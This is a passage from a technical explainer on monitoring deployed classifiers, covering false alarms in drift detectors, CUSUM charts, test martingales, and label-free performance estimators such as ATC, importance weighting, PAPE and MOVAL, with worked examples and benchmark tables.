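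In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated this with Adult Income, a census dataset of about 30,000 people and 14 features. Each day's batch was a random draw from the reference distribution, so every alarm was false. Singh ran five detectors for 30 simulated days with each of five random seeds. One detector, the least-squares density difference (LSDD), estimates how far apart two probability densities are. The table gives the average number of days with an alarm, out of 30.

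| Detector | 50 cases a day | 100 | 150 | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSI, alarm at 0.2 | 30.0 | 29.0 | 12.2 | 1.6 | 0.0 |
| Domain classifier | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Kolmogorov-Smirnov (KS) tests | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| LSDD | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

With 50 cases, PSI behaved as the approximation predicts. The approximation predicts about seven alarm days with 100 cases and fewer than one with 150, but PSI raised alarms on many more days than that. The reason is probably sparse bins. Most people in this dataset have no capital gains and come from the United States, so some bins contain very few cases, and the logarithm in PSI becomes large when a bin is almost empty. *Statistical Properties and Power Analysis of Divergence Measures* (2026) recommends at least 400 cases in the smaller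 sample and an expected count of at least five in every bin. Singh's figure of about 200 cases may therefore be too low for other data.

A team can also replace the fixed cut-off with a chi-squared critical value. At the 5% level, with ten bins and a large reference set, the critical value is 0.34 for 50 cases and 0.017 for 1,000. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) adjusts its critical values in a similar way, because fixed cut-offs indicate the need for a new model too often in small samples and too rarely in large ones. Each test then has a known false alarm rate, but false alarms still accumulate over time.

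Singh's other results are harder to interpret. Fourteen uncorrected KS tests should raise an alarm on about half of all days, and even a single test at the 5% level should raise one on an average of 1.5 days out of 30. The KS tests raised far fewer. They are conservative when many values are tied, as they are for categories coded as numbers, which may partly explain this. But MMD and LSDD, which run only one test a day, also stayed well below 1.5. Singh reports a substantial drop in false alarms after a Bonferroni correction, but the corrected and uncorrected rows in the tables are identical at every batch size. Singh also gives the corrected level as 0.007, although 0.05/14 is 0.0036. The study provides good evidence about PSI on one dataset but little about the correction.

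A low false alarm count is not enough to recommend a detector, because the detector may also miss real drift. When Singh gradually shifted people's ages by 20 years, with 200 cases a day, the KS tests raised an alarm on 90% of the days with drift, PSI raised one on 84%, and MMD never raised one.

### Control charts

Factories had the same problem long before machine learning. Their engineers use control charts, which track a measurement over time and signal when it leaves its normal range. The cumulative sum (CUSUM) chart, which dates from 1954, adds up deviations too small to be convincing on any single day.

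Suppose a screening service tracks the share of women its classifier would recall. Let z_t be the share on day t, measured in standard deviations above its reference average. The chart starts at S₀ = 0 and follows the rule

S_t = max(0, S_{t−1} + z_t − k),

with an alarm when S_t exceeds a threshold h. The allowance k is usually half the shift the service wants to detect. Subtracting it makes the sum drift down when nothing has changed, and the floor at zero stops a long quiet period from building up credit that would delay a later alarm.

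Suppose k = 0.5, h = 4, and z_t on seven successive days is 0.3, −0.8, 1.1, 1.6, 0.9, 2.0 and 1.4. The sum is then 0, 0, 0.6, 1.7, 2.1, 3.6 and 4.5, and the chart raises an alarm on the seventh day, although no single day was very unusual.

By a standard approximation, this chart raises a false alarm about once in 340 days and detects a lasting rise of one standard deviation in about 8 days. A separate test each day with the same false alarm rate would need a threshold of 2.75 standard deviations and take 25 days on average. For a jump of three standard deviations, both take about two days. (A second chart with the signs reversed would watch for falls.)

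For each observation, the general form of CUSUM adds the logarithm of the ratio between its probability after the change and its probability before. No other score gives a shorter detection delay in the long run, but the team has to know the distributions before and after the change. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), which applies CUSUM to language model output, notes that if these distributions are badly wrong, the chart accumulates noise instead of signal.

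In *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024), Zamzmi, Nelson and colleagues, including several scientists at the US Food and Drug Administration, proposed monitoring data drift with statistical process control. *SHIFT-JEV* (2026) applied one such method, CUSUM, to streams of decisions by language models. Its best charts detected 97–100% of the strongest shifts to a new domain or new classes, after 2 to 13 items on average. They detected almost no label shift, because each input still looked familiar and the model stayed as confident as before. The thresholds were chosen in simulations to give false alarms in 5% of streams, but the detectors' false alarm rates on new streams without a shift ranged from 3% to 10%.

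*Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* also describes its method as statistical process control, but the method tests one window at a time. It divides the training, reference and deployment data into batches and measures the distance from each training batch to a reference batch and to a deployment batch. A paired t-test then checks whether the two distances differ on average. In simulations without drift, its false alarm rate was 3–6% depending on the distance measure, which is close to the 5% target for one window. A team that ran the test daily would therefore still face the 79% monthly false alarm rate.

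### Test martingales

A *test martingale* limits false alarms without the team having to know the distribution of the data. It treats monitoring as a series of bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed. The bettor starts with a wealth of 1. Each bet is fair if the hypothesis is true, so the wealth should grow substantially only if the hypothesis is false.

The monitor gives each new case a score that needs no label, such as the entropy of the classifier's output, which is high when the prediction is uncertain. It then computes a *conformal p-value*, which is essentially the share of comparison cases with a score at least as high. If nothing has changed, this p-value is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. If predictions have become less certain, small p-values become more common.

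Before seeing each p-value, the bettor chooses a function of p that averages 1 when p is uniform. One simple choice is 2(1 − p), which pays off when p is below 0.5. After each case, the monitor multiplies the wealth by the value of this function. Here are seven cases:

| Case | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p-value | 0.62 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.15 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
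| Factor 2(1 − p) | 0.76 | 1.30 | 1.80 | 1.92 | 1.70 | 1.96 | 1.84 |
| Wealth | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.78 | 3.41 | 5.80 | 11.4 | 20.9 |

To keep the false alarm probability at or below α, the monitor raises an alarm when the wealth reaches 1/α. At α = 0.05 the threshold is 20, so the alarm comes at the seventh case. Ville's inequality guarantees that, if nothing has changed, the probability that the wealth *ever* reaches 1/α is at most α. If bettors stop on reaching 20, at most one in 20 can reach it, because fair bets cannot raise the average wealth above 1. The team can therefore check the wealth after every case, indefinitely, and the false alarm probability still won't exceed α.

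Betting this aggressively is risky, because a single p-value near 1 wipes out almost all the wealth. In *Retrain or not retrain*, Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021) use the milder functions 1 + ε(p − 0.5), where ε is −1, 0 or 1. They divide the wealth equally among the three at the start and redistribute 1% of it at every step, so the monitor can respond to p-values that are too small or too large. They tested this by training models on white wines and then switching the incoming data to red wines. The score that revealed the switch fastest was the distance from each wine to the nearest one in the training data, which requires no labels. With an alarm threshold of 100, its median delay was 29 wines.

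### Ever raising a false alarm, or raising one on average every so often

Ville's inequality limits the chance of a false alarm over the whole life of the monitor. Control charts usually come with a weaker guarantee on the *average run length*, the average time until a false alarm when nothing has changed. A daily 5% test has an average run length of 20 days. Even a monitor with an average run length of 1,000 days will almost certainly raise a false alarm eventually.

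The time to a false alarm also varies widely around its average. Vovk and colleagues simulated a monitor with a target of one million cases. The mean time to a false alarm was 1.125 million cases, but a quarter of the runs raised one within 320,000 and another quarter took more than 1.56 million. In *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, Saha and Ramdas (2026) show that, for a broad family of detectors with a guaranteed average run length of A, the probability of a false alarm within the first m steps is at most m/A. At A = 1,000 days, the bound is 3% for the first month and 36.5% for the first year.

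The stricter guarantee slows the detection of late changes. Without a shift, the bettor's wealth almost always shrinks, because losing bets reduce it by more than winning bets restore. In the simulations of Vovk and colleagues, the median wealth after a million cases was 10⁻¹⁷²⁰. A shift at that point would go unnoticed for a very long time while the bettor won back the losses. Their remedy is a CUSUM version that raises an alarm when the wealth has grown by a large factor since any earlier moment. It detects late changes, but it guarantees only an average run length. *E-detectors* (Shin, Ramdas and Rinaldo, 2022) develops this approach into a general method that makes few assumptions about the data.

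In *Monitoring for Shifts at Unknown Times*, Liu, Prinster and Orabona (2026) keep the stricter guarantee and reduce the delay. They divide the initial wealth among many bettors, each of whom starts betting at a different time. A bettor who starts just after the shift has lost nothing by then but has only a small share of the wealth, so the delay grows with the logarithm of the time before the shift. Liu and colleagues prove that no method with this guarantee can avoid this growth. In their experiments, when the shift came after 4,000 to 8,000 unchanged cases, the new method detected it two to five times faster than earlier martingales.

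The choice depends on what happens after an alarm. If somebody investigates each alarm and then restarts the monitor, the average run length translates directly into workload. If an alarm takes the model out of service or starts an expensive retraining, a limit on the probability of ever raising a false alarm is more useful.

### Delay and the choice of window

Reducing false alarms costs less delay than one might expect. If a score is normally distributed and its mean shifts by δ standard deviations, the typical delay of a good detector with average run length A is roughly

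ln(A) / (δ²/2) cases.

For δ = 0.5 and A = 1,000, the delay is about 55 cases. Raising A to one million only doubles the delay to about 110 cases, but halving the shift while keeping A at 1,000 quadruples it to about 220.

A team that tests separate windows must choose a window length, and the right length depends on the size of the shift. A window needs about 25 cases to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise of half a standard deviation at the 5% level, and about 620 for a rise of a tenth of a standard deviation. A clinic with 20 patients a day would fill the shorter window in just over a day, but the longer one would take a month, and the model would keep making predictions in the meantime. Almansour and Tonguz found that larger windows generally improved detection in aerial photographs. They measured only the computing time in the delay, because the time needed to fill a window depends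 on how fast data arrive.

Many teams use a sliding window that drops the oldest case when a new one arrives. Successive tests then share nearly all their data, so their results are highly correlated and the calculation for independent days no longer applies. Cobb and Van Looveren (2023), in *Towards Practicable Sequential Shift Detectors*, found that thresholds designed for a single test can make the actual false alarm rate orders of magnitude lower than the stated limit. The detector then misses shifts it could have caught at the false alarm rate the team was willing to accept. It is better to simulate the whole monitoring process on reference data and set thresholds that give the desired time between false alarms.

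### Fixed or moving reference data

The comparison cases can stay fixed or change over time. Classical conformal martingales add every new case to the comparison set, which makes successive p-values independent when nothing has changed. After a shift, however, shifted cases accumulate in the comparison set, so later ones look less unusual. Shaer, Bar and colleagues (2026) call this test-time contamination in *Testing For Distribution Shifts with Conditional Conformal Test Martingales*. In one of the wine experiments, the martingale stopped growing after about 900 red wines.

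A reference set that moves with the data, such as the previous month's cases, can also miss gradual drift. Suppose a service screens 500 women a month and the share with dense breasts rises by one percentage point each month, from 40% to 60%. Two samples of 500 have to differ by about six points for a 5% test to raise an alarm. A comparison with the previous month will therefore usually miss the change, while a comparison with the original data has about an even chance of detecting it by the sixth month. A fixed reference set is needed to test whether current conditions still match those at validation.

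A fixed reference set introduces a different error. If its scores are slightly low by chance, new cases will keep looking slightly high, and a bettor can profit even when nothing has changed. To correct for this, Shaer and colleagues penalize every bet in proportion to the uncertainty about the reference distribution. A standard 95% confidence band for that distribution has a half-width of 0.04 with 1,000 reference cases and 0.30 with 20. P-values lie between 0 and 1 and average 0.5 without a shift, so a penalty of 0.30 removes most of what a bet could win.

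Kuang and Xia (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Distribution Shift Detection via Predictive Rank Martingales*, avoid the penalty by calculating the exact odds. The n reference scores divide the number line into n + 1 gaps. If nothing has changed, the probability that case t falls into a given gap is

(1 + number of earlier new cases in that gap) / (n + t).

A gap that already contains many cases is probably wide, so the next case is likely to fall in it too. Bets at odds that account for this are fair even though the monitor keeps reusing the same reference data.

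Kuang and Xia tested this on CIFAR-10 photographs with severe blur, noise and other corruptions, using the entropy of a classifier's output as the score. The table gives the number of corrupted images each method needed to reach an 80% detection rate.

| Method | 20 reference images | 30 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reference, exact odds | 28 | 23 | 20 |
| Fixed reference, penalty | not within 5,000 | 3,757 | 94 |
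| Growing reference | 176 | 61 | 40 |

The penalty matters much less with large reference sets. In simulations with 1,000 reference cases, the exact method needed only 10–23% fewer observations than the penalized one. Both methods tested only for upward or downward shifts in the scores. They almost always missed an increase in spread around the same centre, which a bet on the spread almost always detected. A team can divide its initial wealth between bets on shifts and bets on spread and keep the same false alarm guarantee.

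Longer monitoring cannot make up for a very small reference set, because new cases eventually reveal the full current distribution but add nothing to what the team knows about the original one. With 20 reference cases and α = 0.05, Kuang and Xia's formula gives at most a 72% chance of ever detecting a shift of half a standard deviation in a normally distributed score. This limit applies to every method that guarantees its false alarm rate for all possible distributions.

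### Seasonal cycles and correlated cases

Some changes in the data are routine, as in Cobb and Van Looveren's example of a skin lesion model whose patients' ages vary over the day. The model was trained on all ages, so the variation is not a problem, but every morning's batch differs from the full reference set and a sufficiently sensitive test would raise an alarm every day. These are not false alarms in the statistical sense, because the distributions do differ, and a stricter significance level would only make the test less sensitive to real faults such as a broken camera.

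The simplest remedy is to compare new data with reference data from similar conditions, such as Monday mornings with earlier Monday mornings, if there is enough of it. In Cobb and Van Looveren's more flexible method, the team names a context variable, such as age, and the test responds only to differences that the context cannot explain. *WATCH* (Prinster, Han and colleagues, 2025) instead reweights the comparison cases to adapt to mild covariate shift, although its main martingale requires labels.

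Correlated cases cause false alarms. A mammogram usually consists of four images, and a woman's breast density is nearly the same in all of them. If a service treats 500 images from 125 women as independent, it overstates its sample size by a factor of four. If the reference sample also has four images per woman, a KS test with a nominal level of 5% would raise a false alarm about 70% of the time. Using one value per woman solves the problem.

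Correlation over time is harder to remove because it can extend over long periods, as when one clinic sends all its patients in the same week. *A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels* (2026) studied monitors of a classifier's errors on streams with such correlation. A correction estimated from only the first 600 steps missed the longer-range correlation, and the false alarm rate stayed between 56% and 74%.

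## Estimating accuracy from confidence scores and reweighted reference data

A drift alarm can show that a screening service's images have changed, but not whether its classifier is now right 94% of the time or 84%. Performance estimators estimate this accuracy without labels for the new images. Some calculate it from the model's confidence scores on the deployment data. Others recompute accuracy on the labelled reference data, giving more weight to the kinds of cases that have become more common. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* (2022) that no estimator works for every kind of shift, so both approaches need an assumption about how the data has changed.

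### Average confidence

The simplest estimator is *average confidence*, the mean confidence of the model's predictions in a deployment batch. Kivimäki, Białek and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-Based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, prove when it is correct. Let S be the confidence of a prediction, and let C equal 1 if the prediction is right and 0 if it is wrong. If the model is perfectly calibrated on the deployment data, P(C = 1 | S = s) = s for every s. Averaging over the confidence values that occur in deployment gives

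E[S] = E[P(C = 1 | S)] = P(C = 1),

and P(C = 1) is the accuracy. The share of hard cases can change freely, as long as the model's confidence on them is low enough to match.

The same assumption also gives an interval for accuracy. Each prediction is correct with probability equal to its confidence, so if errors are independent, the number of correct predictions follows a *Poisson binomial distribution*, which generalizes the binomial to trials with different probabilities of success. Its mean is the sum of the confidences s_i, and its variance is Σ s_i(1 − s_i). For the earlier batch of 1,000 predictions, 600 with 95% confidence and 400 with 70%, the mean is 850 and the variance is 28.5 + 84 = 112.5, so the standard deviation is 10.6. The 95% interval for the batch's accuracy therefore runs from about 82.9% to 87.1%.

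Kivimäki and colleagues tested these intervals on simulated predictions that were calibrated by construction. With batches of 100 to 500 predictions, the intervals contained the batch's true accuracy about 95% of the time. However, they account only for chance variation, not calibration error. If a model is overconfident by five percentage points, a larger batch narrows the interval, but the estimate at its center is still five points too high.

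Covariate shift can cause such an error even though every input keeps the same chance of being positive. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of disease to 200 reference patients, 100 younger and 100 older. If 20 of the younger patients and 40 of the older ones have the disease, the score is calibrated for the group as a whole. But if older patients later outnumber younger ones three to one among those who get this score, 35% of the patients with this score will have the disease, while the model still gives 30%.

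In a second experiment by Kivimäki and colleagues, this effect made the estimate badly wrong for logistic regression. They generated cases with two features and made the label depend on the distance from a circle. They calibrated seven kinds of classifier on 25,000 reference cases, then raised the share of hard cases in deployment from 20% to 60% and estimated accuracy on batches of 500. XGBoost, which combines many decision trees, could learn the circle, and its average confidence was off by only about 1 percentage point at every level of shift. Logistic regression can only draw a straight boundary, so it gave similar scores to easy and hard cases. Its calibration error on the reference data was only 0.1%, but when its accuracy fell from 80% to 52%, its average confidence barely changed and was 27 points too high.

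### Difference of confidences

Neural networks are often overconfident even on reference data. *Difference of confidences*, which Guillory and colleagues proposed in 2021, subtracts this overconfidence:

estimated accuracy = reference accuracy + (mean deployment confidence − mean reference confidence).

Suppose a network has an accuracy of 92% and a mean confidence of 96% on the reference data. If its mean confidence in deployment is 90%, the corrected estimate is 86%, while average confidence would give 90%. The correction is right if the network is still overconfident by four points in deployment, but overconfidence often grows under shift. If a model is calibrated on the reference data, the correction is zero and the two methods agree.

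In a more elaborate version, the team corrupts copies of the reference data, for example with blur or noise, and fits a regression to learn how much accuracy falls per point of lost confidence. The quality of the estimate depends on whether the corruptions resemble the real shift.

### Average thresholded confidence

*Average thresholded confidence* (ATC), introduced by Garg and colleagues, counts low-confidence cases instead of averaging confidence scores. It sets a threshold so that the share of reference cases below it equals the error rate on the reference data. The estimated error rate in deployment is the share of deployment cases below the same threshold. For example, if a model is 92% accurate on 1,000 reference cases, the threshold is the confidence that has 80 of those cases below it. If 150 of 1,000 deployment cases fall below it, the estimated accuracy is 85%. The score compared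 with the threshold can be the confidence itself or the negative entropy of the model's output, which takes all the classes into account.

The cases below the threshold are not necessarily the wrong ones. Perhaps 45 of the 80 are wrong and 35 are right, in which case another 35 errors lie above the threshold. The two groups of 35 cancel out. For the estimate to be exact in deployment, they must still cancel:

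P(correct and below the threshold) = P(wrong and above the threshold).

ATC's estimate can be wrong even when the model is perfectly calibrated. Suppose the reference data consist of 800 clear cases with 96% confidence and 200 unclear ones whose confidence varies around an average of 76%. The model makes 32 errors on the clear cases and 48 on the unclear ones, so ATC sets its threshold so that 80 cases fall below it. All 80 are unclear cases, and they make up 40% of that group. If the number of unclear cases rises to 375 in 1,000, 150 fall below the threshold and ATC estimates an accuracy of 85%. The model, still calibrated, makes only 115 errors, 25 on clear cases and 90 on unclear ones, so its accuracy is 88.5%, the same as its average confidence. ATC's estimate is too low because all the cases below the threshold come from the unclear group, but only 48 of the 80 reference errors do.

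The same bias can help if the shift makes the model overconfident. If the error rate on unclear cases rises from 24% to a third, the model makes 150 errors in total. ATC's estimate of 85% is then exact, while average confidence is 3.5 points too high. This may be why ATC has done well on neural networks under shift but less well on calibrated models of tabular data.

Garg and colleagues prove that ATC is exact in one toy problem, where a classifier relies on a dependable feature and on a cue that usually goes with the label. Both the errors and the low-confidence cases come from the group in which the cue is misleading, so if that group doubles in size, both double. ATC overestimates accuracy if the dependable feature also weakens in deployment.

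### How large the errors were on images and text

Garg and colleagues trained networks on one dataset and estimated their accuracy on shifted datasets, using the true labels there only to measure the estimates' errors. They first applied temperature scaling, which divides a network's raw outputs by a constant chosen to improve calibration on the reference data. The table gives the average absolute error in percentage points, using entropy as the score for ATC. ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, and Living-17 and Nonliving-26 are classification tasks built from it.

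| Data and shift | Average confidence | Difference of confidences | ATC |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, newly collected test set | 6.9 | 6.1 | 2.9 |
| ImageNet, natural shifts | 6.0 | 5.8 | 0.8 |
| ImageNet, artificial corruptions | 8.5 | 7.9 | 4.9 |
| Satellite images | 12.8 | 4.5 | 2.7 |
| Amazon reviews | 2.4 | 2.3 | 1.6 |
| Living-17, familiar subgroups | 10.5 | 10.1 | 4.2 |
| Living-17, new subgroups | 26.1 | 25.7 | 11.4 |
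| Nonliving-26, new subgroups | 29.9 | 29.3 | 18.3 |

ATC had the smallest error in every row, often by a factor of two or more. The next best method in several tests was based on disagreement between two networks. All the methods did badly when a class contained kinds of object that were absent from the training data, such as unfamiliar breeds in a class of dogs. The network still assigns high confidence to many of the new images it gets wrong, and no correction learned from the reference data can detect this. An average error of 11 or 18 points is too large for most decisions.

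Garg and colleagues fitted a regression for difference of confidences on labelled, shifted data from the familiar subgroups of Living-17. This reduced the method's error on the new subgroups from 24.4 to 13.3 points, still above the 10.2 points of ATC, which used no regression.

These benchmarks date from 2022 and use networks that are now old, and ATC's advantage does not extend to every kind of model. Kivimäki and colleagues ran simulations with classifiers that were not neural networks. After calibration, average confidence had a mean error of 1.3 points when the true boundary was a straight line, compared with 4.9 for ATC. When the boundary was a circle, the errors were 4.2 and 12.6 points. With the straight boundary, ATC did worst on the nearest-neighbour classifier, where its estimate before calibration was off by 22 points even with no shift. This classifier bases its confidence on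 the votes of a few similar cases, so the confidence can take only a handful of values, and there may be no threshold with the required share of cases below it.

The results also help explain why Guillory and colleagues found that calibrating a network first made average confidence worse, while Garg and colleagues found that it nearly always helped. Neither group reported how well calibrated its models were on the shifted data. In the simulations, calibration error on the shifted data almost completely determined the error of average confidence for calibrated models, with a correlation of 0.98 for the straight boundary and 0.99 for the circle.

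### Precision, recall and other measures

For a rare disease, a team needs to know more than the model's accuracy. *Precision* is the share of flagged cases that are positive. *Recall*, another name for sensitivity, is the share of positive cases that the model flags. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the two.

Calibrated probabilities are enough to estimate a binary classifier's confusion matrix without labels. Let p_i be the calibrated probability that case i is positive. Among the cases the model flags as positive, the expected number of true positives is the sum of p_i, and the expected number of false positives is the sum of 1 − p_i. Among the remaining cases, the same two sums give the expected numbers of false negatives and true negatives, respectively.

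Suppose a model flags 100 of 1,000 patients, with an average probability of 60%, and gives the other 900 an average probability of 2%:

| | Has the disease | Does not have it |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 60 | 40 |
| Not flagged | 18 | 882 |

The estimated accuracy is 94.2%, precision 60%, recall 77% (60/78), and F1 0.67. To estimate the area under the curve (AUC), the team repeats the calculation at every threshold.

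Calibration errors affect some of these estimates far more than others. If the 900 unflagged patients actually have a 4% chance of disease, there are 36 missed cases rather than 18. Accuracy falls by only 1.8 points, to 92.4%, but recall falls by more than 14 points, to 62.5%. A two-point calibration error among the low scores is easy to overlook, but it makes the estimated recall useless. A service concerned mainly with missed cancers therefore needs its lowest probabilities to be accurate.

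### Importance weighting under covariate shift

*Importance weighting* uses the reference labels again and does not need calibrated confidence. Each reference case gets the weight

w(x) = Q(x)/P(x),

which measures how much more common its kind is in deployment. The estimated accuracy is the weighted average

(1/n) Σ w(x_i) I[f(x_i) = y_i],

where I is 1 if the prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. Under covariate shift, the model's chance of being right on a given input does not change. Only the frequencies of the inputs change, and the weights correct for that.

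Suppose a classifier is 85% accurate on women with dense breasts and 95% accurate on other women. If 40% of the women in the reference data have dense breasts, its accuracy on that data is 91%. If the share rises to 60% in deployment, each reference woman with dense breasts gets a weight of 1.5 and each of the others a weight of 0.67, so the estimated accuracy is 0.6 × 85% + 0.4 × 95% = 89%.

With many features, a team cannot simply count the cases of each kind. It can train a domain classifier, like the one in the two-sample test, to output the probability h(x) that a case comes from deployment. The weight is then

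w(x) = (n_reference/n_deployment) × h(x)/(1 − h(x)).

With equally large samples, a reference case that looks 75% likely to come from deployment gets a weight of 3.

The estimate becomes unstable when the reference and deployment distributions overlap little. Suppose only 10 of 1,000 reference cases resemble a group that now makes up half of the deployment data. Each of the 10 then gets a weight of 50, and the other 990 get about 0.5 each. Each wrong prediction among the 10 lowers the estimated accuracy by 5 percentage points. The 1,000 weighted cases carry about as much information as 40 equally weighted ones, according to a standard formula for the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw².

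If nothing in the reference data resembles the new group, reweighting cannot account for that group. The estimate then covers only the deployment data that resembles the reference data, and the calculation does not show this. A team can look for such cases with outlier checks and by examining the largest weights. The problem is worse with images, because a domain classifier may learn to separate two scanners perfectly. Every reference image then gets an h(x) near zero, and the weights become meaningless.

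The weights can instead depend only on the model's output, which avoids comparing whole images. Garg and colleagues tested a version that weighted reference cases by confidence. Its errors were similar to those of difference of confidences, including 31.5 points on the new subgroups of Nonliving-26. These errors occurred because reference and deployment images with the same confidence were not equally likely to be classified correctly.

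### Reweighting under label shift

Under label shift, the weight is Q(y)/P(y), the factor by which each label's frequency has changed. The earlier equation for black box shift detection gives the new frequencies. The screening model flags 80% of women with cancer and 10% of healthy women, so a flag rate of 11.4% implies a prevalence of 2%.

If the prevalence rises from 1% in the reference data to 2%, each reference woman with cancer gets a weight of 2 and each healthy woman a weight of 0.99. The estimated accuracy hardly changes, from 89.9% to 89.8%. Precision, the share of flagged women who have cancer, almost doubles, from 7.5% to 14%. The estimated sensitivity always stays at 80% because the method assumes that cancers look the same as before. If a new scanner makes small tumours harder to see, the method cannot detect the resulting drop in sensitivity.

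The estimate also needs a large batch. With 1,000 women, the flag rate has a standard error of about 1 percentage point. Dividing by 0.70, the gap between the two groups' flag rates, gives a standard error of about 1.4 points for the prevalence. The estimated prevalence is 2%, so the batch is compatible with a true prevalence anywhere from zero to more than twice the estimate.

Inputs and labels can also change in ways that fit neither assumption. *Estimating and Explaining Model Performance When Both Covariates and Labels Shift* (2022) considers the case where the labels and a few features change together, while the distribution of the other features given these stays the same. Its method, SEES, had smaller errors than methods designed for only one kind of shift. *Entropic Projection Alignment* (2026), which proposes a competing method, found in experiments with linear models that two versions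 of SEES gave poor estimates when the change in performance was large. A more flexible assumption does not guarantee a good estimate, because the team still has to identify the shift from unlabelled data.

### Recalibrating for the deployment distribution

PAPE (probabilistic adaptive performance estimation) combines importance weighting with the expected confusion matrix. Białek, Kivimäki and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating Model Performance Under Covariate Shift Without Labels*, describe the method, which appeared at the NeurIPS conference in 2025. It has four steps:

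1. Train a domain classifier on the reference data and the deployment batch.
2. Convert its outputs into a weight for each reference case.
3. Fit a calibration curve from the model's scores to the true labels in the reference data, using these weights.
4. Apply the curve to the scores in the deployment batch and compute the expected confusion matrix.

In the example of the 200 patients with a 30% score, the third step gives each older patient a weight of 1.5 and each younger one a weight of 0.5. The weighted share with the disease is (60 + 10)/200, or 35%, which is the correct probability for the deployment data. The curve changes only the performance estimate, not the model's predictions.

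If the recalibrated probabilities have an average calibration error of at most α on the deployment data, the accuracy estimate is off by at most α, apart from sampling error. The same guarantee holds for other measures that average over individual cases, but not for F1. As with average confidence, α is unknown without labels. Here α depends on the quality of the weights, and the method fails if the relation between inputs and labels changes.

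PAPE should be more stable than plain importance weighting because it averages probabilities instead of outcomes that are either 0 or 1. Białek and colleagues prove that its variance is no larger than that of importance weighting if there is no shift, the weights are exact, and the model is calibrated. When there is a shift, either method can have the smaller variance.

### The comparison on census data

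Białek and colleagues tested the estimators on US census data from all 50 states, using five prediction tasks, including income and employment. They trained five kinds of model on data from 2015, used 2016 as reference data, and estimated performance in 2017 and 2018 on batches of 2,000 people. This gave 959 model-dataset combinations and 36,557 batches.

The table gives the average absolute error in standard errors. One standard error is how much a measure typically varies between random batches of 2,000 from the reference data. For a model with 80% accuracy, it is about 0.9 percentage points.

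| Method | Accuracy | AUC | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assume no change since 2016 | 1.62 | 1.45 | 2.53 |
| ATC | 1.58 | 1.90 | 2.97 |
| Difference of confidences | 1.13 | 1.37 | 2.56 |
| Expected confusion matrix, ordinary calibration | 1.08 | 1.07 | 1.03 |
| Importance weighting | 1.04 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| PAPE | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.90 |

For a model with 80% accuracy, PAPE's error would be about 0.9 percentage points, compared with 1.4 for assuming that accuracy had not changed. Its advantage over importance weighting would be less than 0.1 points. There was little room for improvement, because random variation between batches would cause an error of about 0.8 standard errors even if the estimate were exactly the model's underlying accuracy. The differences were larger for F1 and for batches in which performance had changed a lot. When the change was within two standard errors, assuming no change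 was accurate enough.

ATC was hardly better than assuming no change when estimating accuracy, and worse when estimating AUC and F1. But its inventors designed it only for accuracy, and Białek and colleagues extended it to the other two measures.

Three of the four authors work at NannyML, which develops monitoring software, and two of them also co-wrote the study of average confidence. They have an interest in the success of such methods, and they chose the data and implemented the competing methods. The small gap between PAPE and importance weighting is therefore worth checking independently. The finding that both methods did better than assuming no change is more convincing, since the authors did not invent importance weighting.

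Białek and colleagues also tested the estimators on eight datasets from TableShift, a benchmark with larger shifts that may not be pure covariate shift. PAPE again had the smallest error for accuracy, at 1.52 standard errors, followed by importance weighting at 1.59. Assuming that accuracy had not changed gave an error of 2.11. But the data used to fit the estimators included labelled cases from the shifted populations. A team would not have such cases for a new population, so the errors in practice could be larger.

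In one case that Białek and colleagues examined in detail, all the methods became less accurate with smaller batches, and importance weighting lost the most accuracy. They recommend PAPE mainly for data with few features, because reliable weights require more labelled reference cases as the number of features grows.

### Class imbalance and medical images

A model can be well calibrated overall and still have opposite calibration errors in different classes. Networks trained on imbalanced data tend to be overconfident when they predict a common class and underconfident when they predict a rare one. Suppose a skin lesion model predicts "benign mole" for 90% of reference cases, with 97% average confidence and 95% accuracy. It predicts "melanoma" for the other 10%, with 47% average confidence and 65% accuracy. Its overall average confidence and accuracy are both 92%. If melanoma predictions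 rise to 30% in deployment, and the confidence and accuracy of each kind of prediction stay the same, overall accuracy falls to 86% but average confidence falls to 82%.

*Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) presents MOVAL, which corrects this by calibrating each predicted class separately. With ATC, for example, MOVAL sets each class's threshold so that the share of cases below it matches the error rate for that class. Another version averages the calibrated probabilities from several methods. For segmentation, where a model marks the outline of an organ or lesion, MOVAL treats every pixel as a case and adds up the probabilities to estimate F1.

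Li and colleagues tested MOVAL on six tasks and 6,572 test settings. Two tasks used imbalanced versions of standard photograph collections, and the others used images of skin lesions and scans of the heart, prostate and brain. The shifts included real changes of hospital or scanner as well as artificial corruptions. Many settings use the same images altered in different ways, so they amount to far fewer than 6,572 independent tests. The table compares the averaging version with the best existing method, in percentage points of absolute error.

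| Task and measure | Best existing method | MOVAL | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classification, accuracy | 4.9 | 3.1 | 36% |
| Classification, AUC | 10.3 | 8.1 | 22% |
| Classification, F1 | 20.6 | 14.8 | 28% |
| Classification, sensitivity | 19.4 | 15.8 | 18% |
| Classification, precision | 27.3 | 24.1 | 12% |
| Heart segmentation, F1 | 7.1 | 3.4 | 51% |
| Prostate and brain lesion segmentation, F1 | 16.1 | 7.7 | 52% |

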